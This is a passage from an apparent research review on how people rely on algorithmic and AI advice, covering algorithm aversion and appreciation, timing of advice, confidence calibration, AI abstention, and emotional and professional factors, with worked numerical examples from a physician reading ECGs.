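| Study | Procedure | Share of advice that was right | When the advice was wrong | When the advice was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan | Answer, then see advice | 50% | Much better than seeing advice first | No clear difference |
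| Kokje and colleagues, first experiment | Request advice if wanted | 92.5% | No clear difference from automatic advice | Slightly worse |
| Kokje and colleagues, third experiment | Answer, then see advice only if it disagrees | 92.5% | Worse than automatic advice | Better |
| Ghosh and colleagues | See the AI's work, then answer a prompt | 2 of 5 tasks | No clear difference from no prompt | No clear difference |

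One reason for the differences is how often the advice was right. In Yan's experiment, people who judged before seeing the advice were about 16 percentage points more accurate when it was wrong and one point less accurate when it was right. At those rates, judging first would improve overall accuracy unless the advice was right more than about 94% of the time. But the adjusted odds imply a loss of roughly four points with right advice, which would lower that threshold to about 80%. A rule that people judge first may therefore bring no gain with a system as accurate as the face-recognition model, even though it clearly helps when half the advice is wrong.

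A person's own first answer can also act as an anchor. Someone who has just given a wrong answer may look for reasons to defend it against correct advice. In the third face-matching experiment, people kept 41% of their wrong first answers after the AI correctly contradicted them, and they felt less confident when they accepted its corrections than when they rejected its mistakes. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study, who also answered first, kept an even larger share of their wrong answers.

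People who see advice immediately also reject some of it, so these figures alone do not prove that answering first entrenches mistakes. In the face-matching experiment, people who saw the verdict immediately made more errors when it was right than those who answered first. A 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues provides stronger evidence. Veterinary radiologists either recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's findings or saw the findings straight away. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether or not it was right.

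Advice on request has a different weakness. People seem to ask for it when they are unsure, which is when they are least able to recognise a wrong answer. They seem not to ask when they are confident but mistaken, so they miss the correction. Kokje and colleagues inferred this from the pattern of requests and did not measure confidence before people asked, but the inference would explain why people relied heavily on the advice they requested without becoming more accurate overall.

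### Memory, screens and workflows

Whether a person sees advice before or after forming her own judgment affects what she looks for and what she can later remember of her own view. Suppose a physician reading an electrocardiogram writes "normal rhythm, some early beats" before she looks at the machine's interpretation. If the two differ, she knows where and can recheck the beats in question. Without that note, she may not be able to tell which parts of her reading came from the tracing and which from the machine.

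A program could control the order by hiding its interpretation until the user enters her own, or by showing it only when the two conflict. Waiting for her answer takes extra time on every case. Showing the interpretation only when they disagree interrupts her less, but it leaves mistakes they share undetected. In the face-matching experiment, people's first answers agreed with the AI on about a quarter of the pairs it got wrong, and nothing prompted them to look again.

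Organisations decide which earlier conclusions people see before they form their own. Suppose a hospital puts the machine's interpretation at the top of each record, a physician signs it, and a cardiologist then reviews the signed report. If each starts from the previous conclusion, both doctors may repeat the machine's error. To find out how often this happens, the hospital could give the cardiologist a random sample of tracings with the earlier conclusions removed.

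## Beliefs about the algorithm and about oneself

When an algorithm disagrees with a reading that a physician has already recorded, she has to decide which to believe. Her decision depends on how likely she thinks the algorithm is to be right and how likely she thinks she is. If she misjudges either likelihood, she may follow wrong advice or reject correct advice.

For a yes/no question, such as whether a tracing shows atrial fibrillation, the comparison is simple. Let a be the machine's accuracy and s the physician's, and assume that their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the machine is

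a(1 − s) / [a(1 − s) + s(1 − a)]

This is more than one half whenever a is greater than s. If she knows nothing else about the case, she should therefore side with whichever is more accurate. In the earlier example, the machine reads 90 of 100 tracings correctly and she reads 80 correctly. They disagree on about 26, and the machine is right on 18 of those.

The table shows what happens when her beliefs are wrong. Her true accuracy is 80% in every row.

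| Machine's true accuracy | Accuracy she expects of the machine | Accuracy she expects of herself | What she does when they disagree | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 80% | Follows the machine | 90 |
| 90% | 70% | 80% | Keeps her reading (underreliance) | 80 |
| 90% | 90% | 95% | Keeps her reading (underreliance) | 80 |
| 70% | 70% | 80% | Keeps her reading | 80 |
| 70% | 90% | 80% | Follows the machine (overreliance) | 70 |
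| 70% | 70% | 60% | Follows the machine (overreliance) | 70 |

A person's false belief about her own accuracy or the machine's changes her choice only if it reverses which of the two she thinks is more accurate. If she is less than 90% accurate and thinks a 90% accurate machine is 99% accurate, she still does well to follow it, although she may check it less than she should. She also needs estimates for the kind of case she is judging, since a machine may read noisy tracings much less accurately than clear ones.

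### Losing confidence after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) argued that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. They give the example of a driver who forgives himself for taking a slow detour but stops trusting a GPS that suggested one.

In the first of five studies, 361 people played the part of an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done. They could earn $1 for each of ten forecasts that came within 5 percentiles of the student's actual standing. Before making these forecasts, they chose whether their own predictions or a statistical model's would count for all ten. One group had first seen the model's results for 15 other students, another had seen their own results, a third had seen both, and a fourth had seen neither.

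The model outperformed people in all five studies. But participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. This also happened when the alternative was another participant's forecasts.

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues offered one explanation for why people distrust reliable automated aids in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003). In their experiments, people used an automated aid to search photographs for a camouflaged soldier. They expected the aid to perform very well, so its errors stood out, and they came to distrust even reliable aids. Telling them why the aid might make mistakes restored their trust, but it also raised trust in aids when that trust was unwarranted.

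High expectations explain why people lose confidence in an algorithm, but not why they then prefer a forecaster with a worse record. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, note that people rejected the model even when they recognised that it did better on average. People must therefore consider more than average accuracy.

Hillel Einhorn suggested in 1986 that people may accept that an algorithm must err but believe that a human could be perfect. Someone who hopes for a nearly perfect forecast might then prefer her own. Under the bonus rule in the admissions study, a forecaster who was off by 2 percentiles half the time and by 40 the other half would earn more than one who was always off by 10, despite a larger average error. The preference would make sense only for people whose own forecasts were nearly right more often than the model's.

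### The belief that one's case is unique

People may also accept that an algorithm is accurate on average but doubt that it is accurate for them. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free assessment of their stress levels. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do it and about 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate. In their other experiments, people who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more, and resistance fell when the researchers described the AI's care as tailored to the individual.

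Such doubts are sometimes justified. The psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema tonight, and an observer who knows he has just broken his leg. The observer should overrule the formula because she has relevant information that the formula does not include. Participants in the admissions study had no extra information, because the model used the same data they did.

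A physician has better reason to overrule the algorithm if she has seen the patient's earlier tracings. But if she finds a reason to make an exception for every patient whose printout she dislikes, most of her exceptions will be mistakes.

### Algorithm appreciation

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people often give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm. In their judge-advisor experiments, everyone doing the same task received the same advice. This advice was an average of other people's answers, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to people or to an algorithm that had calculated it.

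| Task | Participants | Weight of advice from an algorithm | Weight of advice from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Forecast songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict how much someone would like a possible date | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The result of the dating experiment surprised specialists. Logg and colleagues had asked 119 researchers to predict it, and on average the researchers expected participants to give advice from people 0.14 more weight than advice from an algorithm.

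Later work extends the finding to language models. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* (Fu and Hanaki, 2024), students estimated how much of a news article a human had written. They gave more weight to advice from ChatGPT than to advice from other students, but their accuracy improved mainly when the advice they relied on was good.

People can prefer an algorithm to a person and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, Logg and colleagues described the advice as coming either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that used the estimates of 314 people. A typical participant should give one other person's guess the same weight as her own, a weight of advice of 0.5. She should give the average of 314 guesses a weight of 314/315, or almost 1, because her own guess is only one of 315.

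Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They therefore fell 0.26 short of the ideal for the person and 0.66 short for the algorithm. (The paper prints these two shortfalls as if they were average weights.)

Logg and colleagues also compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, who forecast more often in their jobs. Both groups estimated a person's weight and forecast three events, including whether Britain would formally begin leaving the European Union before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people, while the professionals gave little weight to either.

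With the algorithm's advice, the online participants made more accurate forecasts than the professionals. This is limited evidence that discounting algorithms makes experts less accurate, because it covers only three events and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. The algorithm gave a 12% chance of sanctions over a cyber attack, and the sanctions came two days before the deadline.

### How aversion and appreciation can both occur

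The two sets of experiments differ in what people had seen of the algorithm's performance. Participants in Logg and colleagues' experiments received advice without learning how accurate the algorithm had been. People in the 2015 studies who also lacked this information preferred the model to human forecasts or were about evenly split. In those studies, people became averse to the model after they saw it make mistakes.

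People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whether the alternative is their own judgment or someone else's. Logg and colleagues used a task from the 2015 studies, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers, with 403 people who saw no record of past performance. Of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose to have the algorithm's determine their bonus, compared with 66% of those choosing between the algorithm's estimate and their own. The two groups were about equally confident in the algorithm, but people were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's.

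Preferring one's own judgment therefore weakens algorithm appreciation, but algorithm aversion can occur without it. People who had seen the model err also chose another person's forecasts over the model's, even though the person's were worse.

An all-or-nothing choice does not by itself produce aversion either, because the 88% and the 66% come from such choices. But it can make the same attitude look different. A person who gives an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.45 and a human adviser's only 0.30 would count as appreciating the algorithm. But her final answer is still closer to her own first estimate than to the algorithm's, so she might well choose her own if she had to rely entirely on one or the other.

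### Letting people change the output

If people reject an algorithm because they know it will sometimes be wrong, they may accept it when they can correct it. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this by asking 288 people to predict the percentile ranks of 20 high-school students on a mathematics test. They told participants that a statistical model's predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

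Some participants had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own. Others could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, or overrule 10 of the 20 completely. People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify it, and they made better forecasts as a result.

Capping adjustments also limits the damage people can do. If they can move each forecast by no more than 10 percentiles, they can raise the average error from 17.5 to at most 27.5, and only by moving every forecast the full distance in the wrong direction.

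In a second study, the size of the permitted adjustment made little difference to how many people chose the model. If people wanted to modify it only to correct specific errors, they should have preferred being allowed larger adjustments. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control, but not necessarily more of it. People were also more willing to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so this desire is not specific to algorithms.

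Giving people more control over the final decision can also lead them to over-rely on an algorithm even when it performs poorly, according to a 2024 study by Tse and colleagues that Fu and Hanaki cite.

### Overestimating oneself

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) asked 249 people to answer multiple-choice logical reasoning questions with advice from an AI. People who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less, as we would expect if people compare their estimate of their own performance with their estimate of the AI's.

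The design leaves another explanation open. Researchers identify overestimation by comparing a person's estimate of her score with her actual score, so people who score badly are more likely to count as overestimating themselves. Low scorers may also be worse at recognising good advice, whatever they think of their abilities.

He and colleagues then gave some participants a tutorial that showed them the correct answers and explained their mistakes. The tutorial made self-assessments more accurate. People who had overestimated themselves then relied on the AI more appropriately, although He and colleagues describe the overall gains in reliance and performance as limited and not statistically significant. People who had underestimated themselves relied on the AI less appropriately after the tutorial and performed significantly worse.

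He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have given these people an illusion of superiority over the AI. Learning one's true accuracy can have the same effect if one also underestimates the AI. For example, a physician might think that she is right 60% of the time and the AI 70%, when the true figures are 80% and 90%. She underestimates both, but she is right to follow the AI. If training corrects only her belief about herself, she will think that she is better than the AI (80% against 70%) and begin to overrule it. Her accuracy will then fall from 90% to 80%.

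### When an AI agrees with a wrong answer

People can become more confident in a mistake when one AI agrees with them. For *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) organised trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of the game, the human players on a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer.

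The AIs were right more often than the humans. Teams' first answers were correct 42.8% of the time, a randomly chosen AI teammate's answers 59.4%, and the final answers 81.7%. Teams failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 3.9% of opportunities, but this rate rose to 64.5% when one AI repeated the team's wrong answer and the other AI must therefore have had the correct one.

Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. However, siding with the AI that agrees with the team may be a good policy that sometimes fails. If the team and the two AIs make errors independently at the rates above, then out of 1,000 questions, the team and the first AI will both be right, and the second AI wrong, on about 103. They will both be wrong, and the second AI right, on about 138. If two wrong answers match one time in five, the team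 and the first AI will share a wrong answer on about 28 of those 138.

A team that always kept an answer backed by one AI would be right in 103 of 131 such disputes (79%), but its failure rate would be 100% in the 28 disputes where that answer was wrong. To show a bias, researchers would therefore need to compare how teams treated supported answers that were right with how they treated those that were wrong. Agreement between humans and AIs would be almost no evidence that an answer was right if the same false belief misled both so often that their wrong answers matched three times in four.

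### Stated confidence

An AI can help people compare the two estimates by reporting its confidence. A physician who is 70% sure of her reading should follow a machine that reports 90% confidence and overrule one that reports 60%, provided that both she and the machine are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that the answers they give with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

The confidence scores in the trivia tournaments did not meet this standard. On a question about which element is midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one AI answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When humans and AIs disagreed, using the AIs' stated confidence to decide which answer to accept worked little better than chance.

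The players seem to have noticed this. When revising an answer, they cited confidence scores in only 2.2% of their decisions, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AIs and 35.0% for their own knowledge. Decisions that followed confidence scores were right 52.3% of the time. Gor and colleagues inferred these reasons from recordings of the players' discussions, so they could have missed any influence of the scores that the players didn't mention.

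Most chatbot answers don't include a numerical confidence level, so users infer it from the wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared the probability that a model internally assigned to its answer with people's estimates of the chance that it was correct. After reading the model's usual explanations, people overestimated its accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate.

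When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This method depends on how well the model's internal confidence matches its accuracy. If a model has high confidence in a false answer, the reworded explanation will express certainty about it.

### Systems that sometimes give no advice

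A system can also abstain when it is unlikely to be right. Suppose it would answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, but only 10 of the 20 hardest. If it abstains on those 20, it will be right on 70 of the remaining 80, or 87.5%. Users should then give more weight to the advice they receive, though they have to answer the hardest questions themselves.

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI that sometimes withholds advice. Their analysis included 455 people who made eight decisions about personal finance, such as choosing a credit card. Each question had two good options and two or three clearly worse ones. One group received advice every time. The other group learned that the AI would advise only when its advice seemed helpful. The AI gave this group no advice on two of the first six decisions.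 The researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

| Self-rated financial expertise | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% of participants | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference in abstention's effect between the two groups was statistically significant, but the fall among people with lower self-rated expertise was not significant by itself.

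Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to mental burden. People who trust their own judgment tire of reconciling it with advice, and they get a rest when the AI abstains. The rise could also come from a change in belief, because people may take an AI's advice more seriously if they think it gives advice only when that advice is useful. That belief would have been false in this study, since the AI abstained at random and its advice was always sound.

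The comparison group's experience may also explain part of the benefit. In two of that group's first six decisions, the AI recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen a good one. Self-rated experts may have tired of these needless corrections, in which case removing them produced some of the benefit.

Switching more often did not always improve decisions, because on the last two, people who had already chosen one of the two good options gained nothing by switching to the other. An exploratory analysis suggests that abstention also made self-rated experts more willing to accept advice that would improve their decision, but this needs a separate test.

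### How reliance changes over repeated rounds

When people use an algorithm repeatedly, they can revise their beliefs about both it and themselves. *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments in which reliance fell after people saw errors and others in which it rose after they saw accurate predictions. In a 2017 experiment by Andrew Prahl and Lyn Van Swol, one round of bad advice reduced the weight people gave to an algorithm more than the weight they gave to a human expert.

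Gill and colleagues studied 88 people playing 50 rounds of rock–paper–scissors against human opponents. In each round, players made a provisional choice, saw an algorithm's recommendation and could then switch. On average, the share of contradicting recommendations they rejected hardly changed, from 49.0% in the first 25 rounds to 51.3% in the last 25. But players who received more winning recommendations early on rejected fewer later, and those who received more losing ones tended to reject more.

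The next table shows how often players rejected advice, depending on what had happened in the previous round.

| Previous round | After a win | After a draw | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| Rejected the advice | 55% | 56% | 39% |

After following advice, players were more likely to reject it next time if they had drawn than if they had won, but after rejecting advice, they treated a draw like a win. Gill and colleagues conclude that players judged the algorithm more strictly than they judged themselves. The pattern also appeared in an analysis that compared each player's rounds with one another, so it does not merely reflect differences between trusting and sceptical players.

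The trivia players had more success learning when to use AI. When their two AI teammates gave different answers, teams' rate of picking the right one rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds. But experience does not always increase reliance on good advice. In Wolczynski and colleagues' experiment, self-rated experts who received advice every time accepted less of it as the experiment went on, even though the advice was always sound and they received no feedback on whether they were right.

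### Weak algorithms and strong ones

Some of this evidence comes from algorithms that were only slightly useful. In the rock-paper-scissors experiment, always following the advice would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%. With two points for a win and one for a draw, this would add about 4.6 points over 50 rounds, but luck typically moves a player's total by almost six. Players could not reliably have discovered the algorithm's advantage, so a rejection rate of about half is poor evidence that they were irrational.

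The model that people could modify was also weak. If the students' percentiles were evenly spread, guessing 50 every time would give an average error of about 25, compared with 17.5 for the model. Participants therefore had some reason to hope they could improve on it, and their reluctance to accept it unchanged may not apply to a system that is nearly always right.

With a much more accurate system, underreliance becomes the more harmful error. If the physician is right on 80 of 100 tracings and the machine on 99, they disagree on about 21. If she always follows the machine, she loses about one correct reading and gains about 20. She should overrule it only when she has strong evidence about the particular tracing. If she abandons the machine after the one error she is likely to notice, she will misread far more tracings than if she had kept following it.

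Her estimate of her own accuracy then hardly affects her choice, because even a large overestimate may be below 99%. But if she believes she is almost never wrong, she will still reject a lot of good advice. The system also has to be better at the specific task she is doing. The AIs in the trivia tournaments could answer more questions correctly than the humans, but when they answered by themselves in a faster part of the game, 29.4% of their answers were wrong, compared with 20.0% of the humans'. Teams could stop an AI from answering in this part and use its suggestions elsewhere, and eight of the nine teams scored more points by doing so.

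### Self-assessment, confidence displays and reputation

A physician can improve her self-assessment by recording the cases in which she and the machine disagreed and a cardiologist later settled the question. Overall accuracy would be less useful, because she doesn't have to choose between her reading and the machine's when they agree. She should record her own mistakes as well as the machine's, since she may otherwise remember the machine's more easily. Even 26 disagreements would give only a rough estimate, and she would need more to learn whether she does better on particular kinds of tracing.

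The machine's display could also show, for example, how often the machine was right in the hospital's past cases when it reported 90% confidence. If the hospital uses two machines, their scores need to be comparable. Otherwise, when the machines disagree, people will follow the one that overstates its confidence even when the other is more likely to be right.

Beyond a single exchange, people often judge a system by its reputation. The trivia teams initially knew nothing about the AIs they could choose, whose nicknames hid their origins. They came to prefer the better performers. The rank correlation between how highly teams valued an AI and the points it earned was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online. Each correlation is based on only eight systems, and the online one was not statistically significant.

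Companies also act on what they believe customers think of algorithms. According to Logg and colleagues, the clothing service Stitch Fix uses both algorithms and human judgment to choose clothes, but includes a personal note from a stylist in each delivery, which draws attention to the human part. This practice keeps customers from learning how good the algorithm is and, if they would have welcomed its advice, hides a reason to follow it.

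Doctors may judge a new version of a program by their memory of the old one. They may reject correct readings because the old version made mistakes, or trust a worse update because the old version was good and the results still appear under the same name.

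## Emotions that push people toward or away from algorithmic advice

A physician may believe that an ECG machine reads tracings better than she does and still feel uneasy about relying on it to treat a patient. She then has cognitive trust in the machine but not emotional trust. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, traces emotional trust, also called affective trust, to emotional bonds and a sense that the other party cares. In Rehman's survey of 342 AI users in South Korea, people who thought a system was more accurate reported more cognitive trust in it. The survey did not measure emotional trust.

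Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, makes a similar distinction in economic terms. People may reject an algorithm because they doubt its ability or because they find choosing an algorithm unpleasant in itself.

Suppose an error costs $500, the physician is right 80% of the time and the machine is right 90% of the time. Following the machine saves $50 per case on average (0.10 × $500). If she would pay $60 to avoid the unease of following it, she keeps her own reading, even though she knows it is less likely to be right. A colleague who is also right 80% of the time feels no unease but thinks the machine is right only 75% of the time, so he keeps his own reading too.

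| Situation | Uneasy physician | Doubting physician |
|---|---|---|
| An error costs $500 | Keeps own reading | Keeps own reading |
| An error costs $1,000 | Follows the machine | Keeps own reading |
| An error costs $500, and convincing evidence shows the machine is 90% accurate | Keeps own reading | Follows the machine |

When an experiment records only whether people follow algorithmic advice, researchers cannot tell whether people reject it because they doubt its accuracy or feel uneasy about it. Researchers can separate the two by raising the stakes or giving people evidence of accuracy, as long as the unease stays the same.

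### Subjective and moral decisions

People seem most reluctant to use algorithms for tasks they associate with feeling or intuition. *Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) describes six experiments on this reluctance, with over 56,000 participants. One experiment, also summarised in Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), used Facebook ads that offered dating or financial advice from either a person or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the ad for a human adviser and 0.5% on the ad for an algorithm. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. A click shows interest in getting advice but doesn't show whether someone would follow it. Facebook's software also chooses who sees each ad, so the audiences may have differed.

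Another experiment measured reliance on an algorithm that predicted the value of a stock index. Some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive prices. Average reliance was 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second. Among people who had also read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions, the corresponding averages were 0.40 and 0.36.

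The passage about art and emotions also told participants something about what algorithms can do, so their responses may reflect more than a feeling about machines. Castelo and colleagues explain the reluctance mainly by a belief that algorithms work less well on tasks that people approach with intuition. They compared the effects of perceived efficacy and discomfort, and perceived efficacy had the stronger influence on willingness to rely on algorithms, according to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025).

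They also found that people were less willing to rely on algorithms when the stakes were higher. The table shows that a fixed amount of unease would have the opposite effect, because it matters less as errors become more serious. So either the unease grows with the stakes, or people doubt the algorithm's accuracy.

People are not always averse to algorithmic advice on tasks considered subjective. In *Human preferences toward algorithmic advice in a word association task*, participants looked for a word that links several others, as "cheese" links "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". The researchers expected some aversion to algorithmic advice but found consistent appreciation. They suggest that people solve such puzzles more analytically than expected. This is plausible, but a theory is hard to refute if researchers can reclassify a task after seeing the result.

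Another objection is that machines have no standing to make moral decisions. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray argue that people believe morality requires a mind that can both think and feel. In six of their nine studies, people objected to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, and this objection was linked to seeing machines as unable to fully think or feel. In two of those studies, people still objected when the decisions turned out well.

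In the other three studies, the researchers tried to make machine decisions more acceptable by limiting the machine to an advisory role, making it seem more able to feel, or making it seem more expert. Some of these changes showed promise, but the aversion was difficult to eliminate.

Most of this evidence concerns whether a machine should make decisions, but people who receive advice still decide for themselves. They may object to an algorithm making a decision and still shift their own moral judgments towards its opinion, as participants did in the AI-conformity experiment.

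*Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* varied the emotional content of a court case. Across about 600 participants, average trust was 6.64 for a human judge and 5.71 for an algorithmic one. Trust in the algorithm fell further when the case was emotionally complex, but technical complexity made no significant difference. The effect was small, as the interaction between case type and judge type accounted for about 1% of the variance in trust, compared with 7% for judge type alone. Participants only rated their trust, so the experiment does not show whether a real defendant or judge would act differently.

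### Threat to professional identity

A physician who takes pride in reading tracings may feel diminished when a machine corrects her. Rejecting the correction protects her view of herself as an expert. This threat to self-image should be strongest when the system performs a task central to the profession, and it should lead people to rely too little on algorithmic advice.

Most of the direct evidence comes from professionals' self-reports. Ekaterina Jussupow, Kai Spohrer and Armin Heinzl surveyed medical students and physicians in 2022. Those who felt that AI threatened their professional identity reported more resistance to it. But someone who already dislikes a system may describe it as more threatening, so a survey cannot establish which comes first.

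Professionals relied little on algorithmic advice in experiments, but the experiments don't show that they did so because they felt threatened. The dermatologists in Küper and colleagues' study mostly kept their first answers. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' study gave little weight to advice from algorithms, but they also gave little weight to advice from people. General confidence in their own judgment would explain this at least as well as feeling threatened by machines in particular.

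Physicians may also have practical reasons to avoid looking dependent on a machine. In studies by Victoria Shaffer and colleagues (2012), participants read descriptions of physicians making a diagnosis. Participants rated a physician who used a computerised aid less favourably than one who worked alone, but did not give a lower rating to a physician who consulted an expert colleague.

*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) shows mathematically that reputational concerns can lead people to rely too little on algorithms, even without any emotion. In its model, a firm does not know how skilled a worker is. Skilled workers have better information of their own, so they depart from the algorithm more often. Less skilled workers therefore have a reason to depart from it too, even when the algorithm is more accurate than they are, because always agreeing with it would make them look unskilled.

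Researchers could separate the two explanations by letting professionals decide in private. Privacy should remove the concern for reputation but not the threat to their view of their own skill.

### Anxiety, anger and resentment

Anxiety can push people towards advice because an answer offers relief from uncertainty. The best-known experiments on this concern advice from people. Francesca Gino, Alison Wood Brooks and Maurice Schweitzer (2012) made some participants anxious and found that they sought more advice and relied on it more than people in a neutral mood, because anxiety lowered their confidence in their own judgment. The anxious participants were also poor at telling good advice from bad, so anxiety could increase overreliance as well as useful reliance.

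In two earlier experiments, Gino and Schweitzer (2008) induced gratitude or anger that had nothing to do with the adviser. Grateful people took more advice than people in a neutral mood, and angry people took less. Because the advice was useful, the grateful participants also became more accurate.

Journals have retracted other papers that Gino co-authored over concerns about their data, so these findings need independent confirmation. They also don't establish what happens when the advice comes from an algorithm. For example, an angry person may distrust people's motives but see a machine as having none.

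Advice can also provoke resentment by itself. Gavan Fitzsimons and Donald Lehmann (2004) studied consumers who received unsolicited recommendations, some of them from software, that contradicted their first impressions. The consumers deliberately chose against the recommendations rather than just ignoring them. Psychologists call this reactance, the motivation to restore a freedom that seems threatened. In a numerical task, reactance could produce a negative weight of advice, and researchers who trim such values to zero would record people who defied the advice as having ignored it.

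Stress may change which adviser people prefer. In research by Tiffany White (2005), people sought advice from experts when a decision was not emotionally difficult, but when it was, they preferred advisers who seemed benevolent, even if those advisers had less expertise, and felt more confident in their accuracy. A distressed patient might therefore follow a program that seems warm but avoid one that seems only competent. Fear of later regret or blame can also make the patient more or less likely to follow a program, depending on whom the patient expects to answer to.

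### Attachment anxiety

Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to worry more than others about rejection and abandonment in close relationships. Psychologists distinguish it from attachment avoidance, which is discomfort with closeness and dependence. *Who Listens to AI?* (Shu, Jia and He, 2026) tested whether these tendencies affect how people use advice.

In the first experiment, 196 online participants completed a questionnaire about close relationships and estimated a person's weight from a photograph. They then received advice from a human or an AI and gave a second estimate. Participants with higher attachment anxiety gave more weight to the AI's advice but not significantly more to human advice. People high in avoidance showed no significant preference for either source.

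In the second experiment, the researchers tried to change attachment temporarily. They assigned 248 people to exercises that evoked a secure, anxious or avoidant relationship, and then gave them the same task. The pattern for attachment anxiety appeared again. This is stronger evidence than a correlation with personality because the exercises were assigned at random. But each of the six combinations of exercise and advice source had only about 41 people, if the groups were equal.

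Shu and colleagues suggest that AI advice appeals to people who want support but fear rejection. The experiments did not test this explanation, and some details fit it poorly. A human adviser who supplies a weight estimate in an online survey has no obvious way to reject anyone. If fear of rejection put anxious people off human advice, their use of it should have fallen as anxiety rose, but it hardly changed. Perhaps they wanted more support from any source, and fear of rejection cancelled this out only for human advice.

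Shu and colleagues also mention that anxious people may have seen the AI as more objective. If so, a belief about the adviser would explain part of the result. Either way, using AI advice more could have made their estimates better or worse.

### Frustrated needs and academic stress

Students may also turn to AI to escape unpleasant feelings about their work. A survey in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* links dependence on AI to negative academic emotions and frustrated psychological needs. Psychologists usually define these needs as competence, autonomy and connection with others. A student who feels incompetent might become anxious about an essay, expect a chatbot to write a better one, and hand over the task. If this relieves her anxiety, she may do it again next time, and she gets little practice at the skill she feels she lacks.

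The survey is correlational, so frustration could lead students to depend on AI, dependence could leave them feeling incompetent, or a heavy workload could cause both. Most of the 37 studies in the review are also correlational, almost all used questionnaires, and 20 sampled college or university students.

Questionnaires can also exaggerate the connection between anxiety and dependence on AI, because some measures of dependence already include anxiety. One widely used scale counts a feeling of vulnerability and a fear of becoming obsolete as part of dependence, so a correlation between its scores and anxiety reveals little. Another scale combines difficulty in stopping use with statements such as "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend".

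Surveys that follow the same people over time offer better evidence of whether mental health problems or dependence on AI comes first. Shunsen Huang and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that mental health problems predicted later dependence on AI, but not the reverse. Something else could still have caused both. The adolescents also reported how dependent they felt, not whether they accepted wrong answers, and someone could constantly use a chatbot for comfort but still reject its factual mistakes.

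### Does emotion only reflect beliefs about accuracy?

A sceptic could say that unease about an algorithm is just the feeling of doubting it. On this view, people avoid a dating algorithm because they think it will choose badly, and correcting that belief should remove the unease.

Castelo and colleagues' finding that perceived efficacy matters more than discomfort supports this view. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* also supports it, finding that people respond to a perceived mismatch between an algorithm's abilities and the task of the person it would replace. The paper notes that a human and an algorithm seldom do exactly the same job outside an experiment. For instance, a judge may notice remorse or exercise mercy, while a program that predicts reoffending equally well does neither. People who prefer the judge may reasonably believe that the program leaves out part of the judge's job.

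Antoniou tested for aversion that goes beyond such beliefs. In a preregistered experiment, participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with differing information about whether a person or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour human answers. This result suggests that people do not dislike algorithms in every task, though evaluating an answer to an economic question may arouse little feeling.

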